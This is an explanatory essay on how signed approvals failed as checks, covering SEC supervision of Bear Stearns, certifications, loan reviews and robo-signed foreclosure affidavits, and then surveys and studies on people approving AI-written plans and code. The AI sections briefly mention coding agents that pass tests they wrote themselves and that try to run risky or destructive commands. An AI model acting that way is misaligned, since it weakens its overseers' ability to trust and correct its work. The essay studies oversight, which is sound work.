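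The two offices had agreed that Bear Stearns's failure to keep its internal auditors' working papers needed to be settled before approval. According to Kotz's audit, the division accepted the firm's assurance that it had fixed the problem and never verified it. The division replied that its staff later used those papers, and that this confirmed the fix.

Neither office followed up on other findings after March 2007, when the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for these inspections from the inspectors' office to the division. The division considered the earlier findings immaterial and assumed that they still belonged to the inspectors, while the inspectors' office did nothing further because it no longer had the responsibility. The division responded that it had monitored every material issue, and that the findings had in fact been the inspectors' job for well over a year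 after the examination of Bear Stearns.

The program's rules also required each bank's outside auditors to report on its risk controls. The division let the banks' internal auditors do this instead, and Kotz could find no explicit authority for the change. The division claimed it had the authority. It explained that the outside auditors, afraid of being sued, would agree only to a check-the-box review, and it expected the internal auditors to be more thorough. They may have been, but they worked for the banks they were assessing.

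### What supervisors knew about Bear Stearns's models

Bear Stearns's main business was buying and selling mortgage securities, so it depended heavily on models of how those securities would behave. Risk managers were supposed to check these models independently of the traders. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the division's staff knew this check was weak. The model builders, the validators and the traders all sat at the same desk. Bear Stearns had too few risk managers, and they sometimes lacked mortgage expertise. Formal reviews were late, and important staff left during the crisis.

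In 2006 Bear Stearns was concentrating more and more on mortgages, but its risk managers' expertise was mainly in exotic derivatives. Kyle concluded that a review of the mortgage models should have taken place before subprime losses mounted in February 2007, but was still unfinished when the firm collapsed. The division disputed this, saying that the firm had presented three completed model reviews in September 2006 and had gone on to review its mortgage models. It also noted that the firm had hired a new head of model validation in September 2007.

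Bear Stearns's VaR had problems similar to those at UBS. It did not include the risk that investors would demand higher yields on prime and near-prime mortgage securities without backing from a government-linked agency, pushing down their prices. Stress tests could have covered the gap, and the firm had proposed suitable ones when it applied to join the program in 2005. Kyle found no written evidence that Bear Stearns ran these tests or discussed them with the SEC before 2007.

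The risk managers also calculated VaR with different models from the traders', so the SEC received risk estimates that did not match the traders' own. When mortgage assets lost value, the risk managers had difficulty explaining whether the whole market had moved or new information had emerged about particular loans. They sometimes could not explain how the VaR of individual trading desks related to that of the whole firm. Kyle believed that Bear Stearns used VaR "more for regulatory reporting than for internal risk management". The division replied that the firm applied VaR across all its businesses.

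The SEC's supervisors had noticed other warning signs. They knew before Bear Stearns joined their program that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had sometimes exceeded its internal limits. In the spring of 2006 they discussed problems at one of its subsidiaries, and Kyle thought these involved exactly the kinds of risk that led to the subprime crisis less than a year later. But the division's memos did not discuss a scenario in which house prices fell and the mortgage market froze at the same time, and the division did not press Bear Stearns to test for one or to hold fewer subprime loans.

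The division saw its job as checking whether Bear Stearns measured and controlled its risks properly, not choosing the firm's business strategy. It also argued that the firm's scenarios were normal for the industry and that virtually all banks had failed to foresee such a severe fall in house prices. That explains why nobody prepared for the worst outcome, but not why the division let the firm keep expanding its mortgage business while the checks on its mortgage models were weak. Supervisors knew about that weakness and didn't need to forecast house prices to see it.

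The supervisors also never spoke to the directors or senior executives of any of the five banks about how much risk they wanted to take. They could not tell whether Bear Stearns's board knew about the growing mortgage holdings, let alone approved of them.

### How Bear Stearns passed the tests and collapsed

Under the program, each parent company had to calculate its capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. It had to notify the SEC if the ratio fell below 10 percent or seemed likely to. According to Bear Stearns's own data, which the auditors did not verify, the company stayed above 10 percent throughout its time in the program, including the week it collapsed. Yet its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a drop of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped out that equity.

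Both figures can be true because of the risk weights. A firm with $1 of capital and $33 of assets passes a 10 percent test if its risk-weighted assets are no more than $10, so the average dollar of assets must count as at most about 30 cents. (This is only a rough illustration, because the rules define capital differently from shareholders' equity.) The ratio is only as reliable as the ratings and models used to set the weights.

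The SEC's test for liquidity, meaning enough cash or easily sold assets to pay what is due, also rested on a questionable assumption. It required the banks to be able to survive for a year without unsecured loans, but assumed that they could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had to hold at least $5 billion of liquid assets, and in early March 2008 it had about $21 billion. During the week of 10 March, however, lenders refused to lend to the firm even against high-quality securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding through JPMorgan on 14 March, and JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns two days later.

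Bear Stearns had a more realistic view of this danger than its supervisor. In its own analysis, the firm tracked cash over 60 days, which was closer to the speed of a real crisis, and did not assume that secured loans would always be available. It had been trying since November 2006 to get lenders to commit in advance. Those efforts may have helped in the summer of 2007, when two of its hedge funds failed, but they were not enough in March 2008.

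Cox blamed the collapse of Bear Stearns on a loss of confidence in a firm he described as well capitalized and apparently liquid. The auditors, from the SEC Office of Inspector General, thought lenders might have lost confidence because the firm had too little capital. But the office stated that it had not set out to determine why the firm collapsed, and that it had no specific evidence that the problems it found had contributed directly. The audit is therefore much better evidence of what the supervisors knew and approved than of whether stricter supervision would have saved the firm.

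### The SEC staff's objections

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone in charge at Bear Stearns, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part. It said he had relied heavily on informal notes and mistaken them for the division's settled views. The notes were never meant to be final, and the division's senior managers had not seen them.

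Kotz answered that his auditors had spoken with the division's management every week, and sometimes every day, for five months. He had rewritten one finding and removed another after the division's comments, and the division had not replied to two further sets of questions. He also noted that the division agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. But the division often accepted a recommendation while disputing the finding behind it.

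Some of the division's technical objections were reasonable. The auditors had treated the use of market prices to value assets as a sign of weak modeling, but accounting standards prefer recent prices to a model's estimates. The division also corrected a common criticism of the program. One of its former directors had suggested that the 2004 rules removed a limit on how much the banks' brokerage businesses could borrow. The division replied that these large brokers had not been subject to that limit before 2004 because they used another test, in the rules since 1975.

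The division compared its work to building a ten-foot levee where international standards required eight feet, and then facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. The comparison is fair for the capital and liquidity rules, which Bear Stearns more than met. But it does not rebut the findings about unfinished inspections and weak model reviews, where the SEC had not enforced its own procedures or acted on what its staff already knew.

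The public cannot check the whole dispute. Before Kotz released the audit, he deleted 136 references at the division's request, many of them to SEC memos, meetings or comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the finance blog Calculated Risk (2008) in *Grassley*. In the published audit, several passages about Bear Stearns's models have gaps, and part of what the inspectors found before the firm joined is missing.

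Cox accepted the recommendations but blamed the program's design. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he called the program "fundamentally flawed from the beginning", because banks could leave whenever they liked, and said it was ending. But a bank that left would have lost its favorable capital treatment and possibly some of its freedom to operate in Europe, so the SEC had more influence than his statement suggests.

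Cox's staff also saw their powers differently. The division said it had always believed it could require a bank to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. But Kyle found no evidence that it had asked Bear Stearns to raise capital, formally or informally, before March 2008. He thought the division acted as if it had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

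## What the signatures certified

The law required Bear Stearns's top executives to personally certify the firm's published accounts, though the SEC's supervisors never asked its directors how much risk they wanted to take. Other people signed statements about mortgage securities, rating procedures and foreclosures. Most of these signatures covered less than an outsider would have assumed, and some signers had no way of knowing whether their statements were true.

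### What chief executives vouched for

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. From that August, the chief executive and finance chief of every company that filed regular reports with the SEC had to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) barred signers from changing the wording. The table lists the main statements and whether an officer who did not understand the bank's CDOs could honestly make them.

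| What the officer certified | Could an officer who did not understand the CDOs sign honestly? |
|---|---|
| I have reviewed this report | Yes, by reading it |
| Based on my knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact | Yes, if the officer had not learned of one |
| Based on my knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances | Yes, for the same reason |
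| We have designed controls that bring material information to us, and have evaluated them | Only if the controls seemed to work |
| We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in controls and any fraud by managers | Yes, if the officer knew of none |

The words "based on my knowledge" protected an officer who was honestly mistaken. For example, an officer who saw only the incomplete risk reports that UBS's senior managers received could truthfully have said they knew of no misstatement.

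The statement about controls was meant to limit this protection, since officers also had to vouch for the system that kept them informed. But the SEC did not prescribe how to evaluate the controls, which it defined as procedures for recording, processing, summarizing and reporting the required information on time. A risk report that left out most of the risk could pass an evaluation that covered only whether reports arrived on time.

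The SEC described certifying as "reading and thinking critically" about each report. It estimated that this would add five hours per company for a foreign company's annual report. At two minutes a page, that is enough time to read 150 pages, which is less than the prospectus of one RMBS. The figure was a paperwork estimate of extra time, not a limit, but it suggests that the SEC did not expect officers to re-examine what lay behind the numbers.

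An officer who signed a false certificate could face action by the SEC and lawsuits from investors. But the SEC noted that officers were already liable for misleading reports, and that the certificate created a new duty without changing the standard of liability.

### The certificates underneath

Many executives responded by asking their subordinates to sign as well. The law did not require these "sub-certificates", but they spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports a survey of 555 corporate finance officials, over two-thirds of whom had to certify the information they provided, most often account balances and particular disclosures. Morrison's *Benchmarking* (2018) reports a survey of about 100 companies. The most common range was 11 to 20 sub-certifiers for each report, used by 24 percent of companies, while 19 percent used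 50 or more.

A sub-certificate can provide useful information, because the manager of an account knows more about it than the chief executive does. But each manager vouches for only one part. A trader could certify that a CDO tranche was valued according to the bank's model, and a risk manager could certify that the VaR calculation followed the bank's method. Both statements could be true even if the bank had badly underestimated its risk. A chief executive with 50 such certificates would still have none from anyone who had examined the bank's total risk.

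Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, said that some chief executives and finance chiefs think a stack of sub-certificates is all they need before signing their own. Lowe, Pope and Samuels suggest in *An Examination of Financial Sub-Certification and Timing of Fraud* that sub-certification may even discourage people from reporting fraud. An employee who knows that a superior has committed fraud and then certified that there was none may feel less personally responsible for reporting it. This finding is about what employees intend to do, and they might act differently in a real case.

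### The annual certificate for a mortgage security

The company that owned the loans behind an RMBS had no chief executive, so the SEC's staff wrote a different certification form, published in *Compliance by Asset-Backed Issuers with Exchange Act Rules 13a-14 and 15d-14* (2003). An individual had to sign it, but that person could work for the trustee, which acted for the bondholders; the depositor, which had transferred the loans to the company; or the servicer, which collected the borrowers' payments.

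The signer certified that the year's reports included the required payment information, that the servicer had fulfilled its duties, and that the reports disclosed any significant failings an outside accountant had found in the servicing. No financial statements were required for the security. The certification did not cover whether the loans had met the lender's guidelines or whether the borrowers were likely to repay.

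The form allowed an officer of the trustee or depositor who signed it to rely on the servicer's own annual statement that it had complied with its obligations, so the officer could be repeating what the servicer had said about itself. The accountant's report was a separate check, but it covered only the servicing.

The form also let signers name the unaffiliated companies whose information they had "reasonably relied on". The SEC's staff accepted that signers sometimes had to depend on information outside their control, but did not say how to establish that the reliance was reasonable. Signers could collect back-up certificates from the other companies, though this did not reduce their own responsibility. According to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC allows reasonable reliance for ABS/MBS in Sarbanes-Oxley*, the effect was that no party had to certify the validity of information another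 had provided.

### The executive who certified Moody's procedures

In June 2007 Moody's applied to register with the SEC under the previous year's law on rating agencies. Applicants had to describe the procedures they used to determine ratings, and Moody's included its principles for rating committees. The executive vice president in charge of regulatory affairs and compliance certified that the application was "accurate in all significant respects".

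Two months earlier, the committee that left the inflated CPDO ratings in place had broken those principles, and the SEC found that the executive did not know this. Reading the principles would not have shown the executive whether committees followed them. Someone would have had to compare the committees' decisions with the rules. Asking the members might not have worked, since they were hiding the error, but their e-mails would have revealed it.

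The SEC approved the registration on 24 September 2007, and Moody's then published the application on its website. Investors could read its account of how Moody's committees reached their decisions, but the members of one committee knew that the account was wrong in at least one case. In its 2010 report, the SEC warned agencies to take reasonable steps to make sure such statements were accurate, but described no penalty for the executive who had signed. The three managing directors Moody's dismissed were the head of the group responsible for CPDOs and two team leaders.

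### The loan samples

Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton Holdings, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) what the company did and did not check (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The bank buying a pool of loans chose the sample of loans for Clayton to check, generally 10 to 20 percent of the pool. It could choose at random or pick loans it was worried about, and it usually did not tell Clayton which it had done.

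Clayton's reviewers compared each loan file with the lender's guidelines, the bank's own limits, and the lender's electronic data, and checked that the loan complied with the law. They did not confirm that the documents were authentic, so a good forgery could pass. They graded a loan EV-1 if it met the guidelines, EV-2 if it fell short but had compensating strengths, and EV-3 if it failed. When the bank waived a failure, the grade became EV-2W.

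Beal warned that an EV-1 loan was not necessarily good and an EV-3 loan was not necessarily bad. A loan could fail the guidelines for a serious reason, such as an appraisal that did not support the home's value, or a trivial one, such as a credit score of 640 when the guidelines required 650. The title of Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) is therefore slightly too strong. The banks knew that the loans they waived had failed the guidelines, but the grades alone did not show how many were likely to default.

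The small samples mattered more than the waivers, which have attracted most of the attention. The table applies Clayton's overall rates (28 percent of loans failed, and banks waived 39 percent of the failures) to an imaginary pool of 10,000 loans. In this example, the bank chooses its sample at random and drops every failing loan it does not waive.

| What the bank does | Loans it buys | Of these, loans that fail the guidelines |
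|---|---|---|
| No review | 10,000 | 28.0% |
| Reviews 10 percent, waives 39 percent of failures | 9,829 | 26.7% |
| Reviews 10 percent, waives none | 9,720 | 25.9% |
| Reviews every loan, waives 39 percent of failures | 8,292 | 13.2% |
| Reviews every loan, waives none | 7,200 | 0% |

Even a bank that rejected every loan that failed review would have bought a pool in which more than a quarter of the loans would have failed, because it would have bought the other 9,000 unreviewed. The share would be lower if banks had deliberately sampled suspicious loans. A careful buyer who found a failure rate of 28 percent would have reviewed more of the pool, and Beal said that clients did this "on occasion".

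Once Clayton had finished, the bank and the lender held a call to discuss the failing loans and agree on the price and the lender's warranties. Clayton usually took no part and generally did not know which loans the bank bought. *All In*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, states that buyers and securitizers "ignored their own due diligence". Beal's account suggests that they also used it to negotiate better prices. Clayton's reports belonged to its clients. Beal knew of no prospectus that mentioned Clayton's work and no case in which investors or rating agencies had received its reports on failing loans. The bank could use the defects to pay the lender less, while investors in the resulting RMBS did not know that anyone had found them.

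Some lenders had also received warnings from their own staff. At New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, internal auditors gave the loan production department an "unsatisfactory" rating in seven of nine reviews. The president of the lending subsidiary then cut the auditors' budget. The company also closed its quality assurance department, which had reported severe errors in the loans it checked.

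### The foreclosure affidavits

When borrowers stopped paying, servicers in many states needed a court's permission to foreclose. They often asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. To support the request, they submitted an affidavit, a sworn written statement that takes the place of a witness.

Jeffrey Stephan, who signed such affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage, described his work under oath in the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). He led a team of 14 and signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, including deeds and mortgage assignments as well as affidavits. He accepted that he might have been signing around 10,000 a month in late 2009. He had trained for the job for three days beside another team leader, with no written materials.

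Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits and filled in the amounts owed. Stephan's staff printed them and stamped his name on them without checking their accuracy. For each affidavit, he checked the main figures against GMAC's computer system, looked at the borrower's name, and signed. His staff then took it to a notary, whose job was to confirm that the signer had sworn to it. Stephan did not appear before the notary.

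ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that an Ally employee had admitted to never reading the paperwork. But he testified that he checked the figures in every summary judgment affidavit, though he did not read the other paragraphs or know whether they were true. In the case before the court, one of those paragraphs stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but he did not check whether attachments were there. The affidavit also stated that he had custody and control of the loan's records. He could look at the computer system, but he did not control it or know how GMAC kept its data accurate.

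Even the check he described is hard to reconcile with the number of requests. He estimated that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes and that about 400 new requests arrived each day. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours. Both estimates could be right, since not all the documents were affidavits, but in an eight-hour day he would have had an average of 72 seconds per document.

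Stephan did not appear to be cutting corners against his employer's wishes. He believed he was following GMAC's procedures, and his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed. He knew judges relied on the affidavits. He was not the only such signer. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase, who testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

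After Stephan's testimony became public, his employer, by then called Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, called the failure to follow basic legal procedure a "potential fraud on the court", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*. A judge who thought a witness had verified the whole case was relying on a quick comparison of a few numbers. The testimony did not establish that the borrowers had been paying their loans or that the figures were wrong.

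### How signatures multiplied without new checks

In several of these cases, the reliance was circular. Stephan relied on the lawyers to get the affidavits right, and the lawyers then presented his oath to the court as evidence. A trustee could certify a servicer's compliance based on the servicer's own statement. Deutsche Bank's CDO bankers relied on the rating agencies to judge the assumptions behind the ratings, while Moody's relied on lenders and banks for accurate data about the loans. Clayton's reviewers had seen some of the loan files, but a former Clayton executive said the agencies disregarded risks to mortgage quality, according to HousingWire.

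Suppose anyone who properly examines a security has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious defect. If five people examine it independently, the chance that all of them miss the defect is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If one person examines it and the other four sign because of that person's signature, the chance of missing the defect is 40 percent. If all five assume somebody else has looked, nobody will find it. An outsider cannot tell these situations apart, because the document has five signatures in every case.

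Signatures can also make people less likely to examine what was signed. The more people have signed, the less useful another check seems and the harder it is to justify a delay. This happens on software teams when one reviewer approves a pull request because a colleague did, and the colleague approved it because it passed tests that the coding agent had written itself.

### Whether the procedures protected the people in charge

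Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender, told the commission that splitting the mortgage business into separate parts gave each participant "plausible deniability". Brokers said loan quality was the lender's responsibility. Lenders said they had followed the investment firms' guidelines. Those firms and the investors claimed to be "holders in due course", a legal status that can protect someone who buys a debt in good faith from claims about how it was made.

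Critics sometimes call this kind of arrangement an "accountability sink", because people can blame a procedure for a bad decision and nobody has to answer for it. The cases above partly support this. Moody's dismissed managers for what they had known and done, but the executive who signed the false application had a good defense in ignorance. UBS's regulator took no action against individual leaders, and in Australia the firms paid the damages for the CPDO notes. If responsibility depends on proof of knowledge, executives have a reason to avoid learning too much.

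But these outcomes do not show that anyone designed the procedures for this purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate was meant to do the opposite, by attaching two names to a report that thousands of employees had helped to produce. Some people who escaped punishment may also have deserved to, because they relied in good faith on colleagues who deceived them.

Defenders of these procedures mainly reply that no large firm can function without delegation. A chief executive who checked every balance would have no time to run the company, and would usually check less well than the accountants. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* says a company's size and complexity may make sub-certificates necessary in practice. It also warns that nobody may know who is ultimately responsible, and that junior employees' signatures do not replace diligence by the people at the top.

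The reply is correct, but delegation works only if somebody does the examination and the result reaches the person who relies on it. In the foreclosure cases, nobody at GMAC had checked most of what the affidavits stated. Clayton did examine the loans, and its fee did not depend on what it found, which made it a good delegate in that respect. But its findings went no further than the bank that paid for them. Since June 2015, according to the law firm Chapman, American rules have required firms that review loans for asset-backed securities to certify their findings in writing, and rating agencies to publish, with their ratings, the certificates they receive.

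## How people approve AI-written plans and code

Before a change joins a software team's shared code, a colleague of the author usually reads the diff, asks questions and approves it, a step called code review. Coding agents strain this process because they produce many more changes and no person has written them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

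### One change from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it. A developer gives that request to a coding agent, which writes a plan, changes the code, tests it and opens a pull request. A person then approves the change, which merges it into the shared code.

| Step | What the approver sees | Who produced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
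| Plan | A list of intended changes | The agent, from the developer's request | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Permission prompt | A command the agent wants to run, or a file it wants to open | The agent | The effects of the action |
| Diff | Every altered line | The agent | The reason for each choice, and the unaltered code around it |
| Tests | A list of passes and failures | Often the same agent | The cases that no test covers |
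| Summary | A description in plain language | The agent | Independent evidence that the description is right |
| Final approval | All of the above | A developer or a colleague | A record of what the approver read or understood |

In this example, the agent's code checks that the order is active, requests a refund from the payment company, and then marks the order as canceled. If a customer clicks twice, two copies of the code may run at the same time, both find an active order, and refund the customer twice. No line in the diff looks wrong. The agent's tests of cancellations after 59 and 61 minutes both give the right result. The agent's summary, that customers can cancel within an hour, is also correct. To find the fault, a reviewer has to consider what could happen between the refund and the change of status.

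If a colleague had written the code, the reviewer could ask why the refund came first. The colleague might have a reason, such as keeping the order active in case the refund failed, or might realize there was none. An agent can also answer, but the reviewer cannot rely on its answer to explain why the code is that way and has to check it against the code. The only human intention behind the change is the developer's one-sentence request, which did not say which step should come first.

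### Approving the plan and the agent's actions

The plan is usually the shortest thing to read, and mistakes are easiest to fix at that stage. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) analyzed survey responses from 203 users of coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They had discarded about two thirds of the 583 responses they received, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Only 34 percent gave planning a 4 or 5, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53 percent for testing.

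Developers also reported correcting agents mainly over the aim of the work. Asked why they stepped in, with several answers allowed, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But a developer could reasonably approve a plan for the shop that reads "check the time, refund the customer, mark the order as canceled", although that sequence already allows the double refund.

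The agent may ask permission to run a command, install a software package or read a file while it works. These actions need separate review because their effects may never appear in the diff. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services.

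Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 percent, against 43 percent of those who had not). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing the risks was clearly not enough to make people careful, though the gap does not mean that hearing about incidents makes them careless.

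These are people's own estimates of their habits. The question was about how closely they looked, so it does not give the share of requests they granted. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible. Usage records add some evidence about behavior. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of sessions with its agent Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped approving each action and watched the agent's work as a whole instead, which could work well if they were paying attention. But only 20 percent of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not have reconstructed it later from their own records.

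### What reviewers say about AI-written code

The diff takes the longest to read. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Fifty-five percent found it hard to review large changes or changes to many files, and 51 percent had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

A rough calculation supports the first complaint. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and the median respondent spent about three hours a week on code review. If we assume a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, that is enough time for 1,200 lines a week. A single pull request of 5,000 lines would take up all of that reviewer's code review time for about a month.

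Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Almost 65 percent initially trusted the AI-written ones less. The table gives some of their other answers.

| What the respondent reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
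| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Asks for clarification of complicated logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |

The last row may reflect the lack of a human author. Reviewers were less likely to ask someone for an explanation if that person had only prompted the agent. Among the things they spent time on, they also ranked reading the description of the change lower and running the code higher. Of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.7 percent mentioned unclear intent or human understanding, and 29.1 percent mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. One respondent wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to".

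A developer who used an agent can make up for part of this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper on the same survey, that most respondents did not reject AI-written work outright. They were willing to review it if the submitter explained its purpose, limited its size, checked it beyond running the automatic tests, answered questions and would maintain the code. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do the submitter's work.

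Such strict standards are hard to reconcile with another answer in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The two surveys covered different people, which may explain some of the gap. But people comparing human and AI work on a questionnaire are also describing a standard, which they may not meet when busy.

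Developers' public writing offers explanations for why the standard slips. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to label a sample of 3,100 about code review. From the labels they built a causal theory by hand. Three parts of it apply directly to approval:

- When more code arrives than reviewers can handle, they read each change less deeply.
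- Clean, conventional-looking code lowers their guard, so they approve it faster.
- Nobody formed the intent behind the code, so reviewers have to reconstruct it and lack a standard for judging whether the code is correct.

The theory also includes a vicious circle in which reviewers who skim a change learn less about the system, so they are less able to judge the next one. It includes opposing forces too, such as reviewers reading AI code more closely because they distrust it. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a proposal to test. Their sources are public arguments, some from companies selling review tools, and a few may be AI-written. These sources are useful for finding possible causes, but not for estimating how common each one is.

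### What the review records show

Records of real approvals are better evidence of what reviewers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company, where the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labeling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. Output per active developer had roughly doubled since early 2025, and the company's total output had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

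| Measure | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

By these figures, almost a third of pull requests ended up with no human review. Among those that people did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 percent to about 31 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

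A silent approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or skipped it. The number of commented reviews stayed level while each reviewer's load doubled, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it more thinly. They do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. After the mandate, it was just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. It received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing it.

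The company did not see an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against the view that less human reading must quickly lead to broken software. Automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security incidents, faults that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The shop, for example, might not notice its double refunds until somebody checked the accounts. The company was also an unusually favorable setting, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects.

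Late in the study, the company began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. A person may have chosen which changes qualified, but nobody approved them individually.

Results from open-source projects are less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the submitter. Contributors with little previous responsibility for the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review was falling. It was more than 50 percent in mid-2025, and by early 2026 it was approaching the rate for human-written ones, which had held steady at about 14 percent.

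Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes had either more independent review than human-written ones or less, depending on whether they counted the person who started the agent as a reviewer. That person was the only one to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Both ways of counting are defensible. The shop's developer did not write the cancellation code, so reading it would be a real check. But the same developer wrote the request and wants the feature finished, and is likely to overlook whatever the request left out.

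### Whether approvers could explain the code

None of these records show whether approvers understood what they had approved. Two experiments came closer to testing this, though neither asked reviewers to explain a change they had approved in their own work.

In the first, Shen and Tamkin tested how using AI affected developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AI use weakened participants' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average. The participants were learning and writing code, not reviewing it, but the shop's developer is in a similar position because the same person directs the agent and then has to judge its work.

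In the second experiment, Singh and colleagues tested the decision to approve by showing 385 developers proposed code revisions. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Rahman and colleagues report that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The finding about labels is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which many practitioners say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard.

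Some staff at AI companies openly say they now read little or none of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought people had still been reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues selected these remarks to support a proposal for auditing what researchers understand, and three people cannot speak for whole companies. But the three have strong technical skills, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain their remarks.

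Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work. It defines leading as the AI doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. The person could do all of that by judging results alone, without understanding the work.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for developing and running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner started writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he used AI agents to rewrite it in another language, Rust, so that it did the same things. He disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, that he worked there, and that he had used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic therefore stood to benefit from a report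 that the rewrite had succeeded.

At 400 lines an hour, reading the original program's 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 weeks of full-time work. *The Rustification of Bun*, a news item reposted on a forum, reports that the whole port took 11 days, or 264 hours including nights, and cost about $165,000 at list prices. It puts the new code at over a million lines, which would take more than 2,500 hours to read. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough for more than three hours of reading. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do the port by hand.

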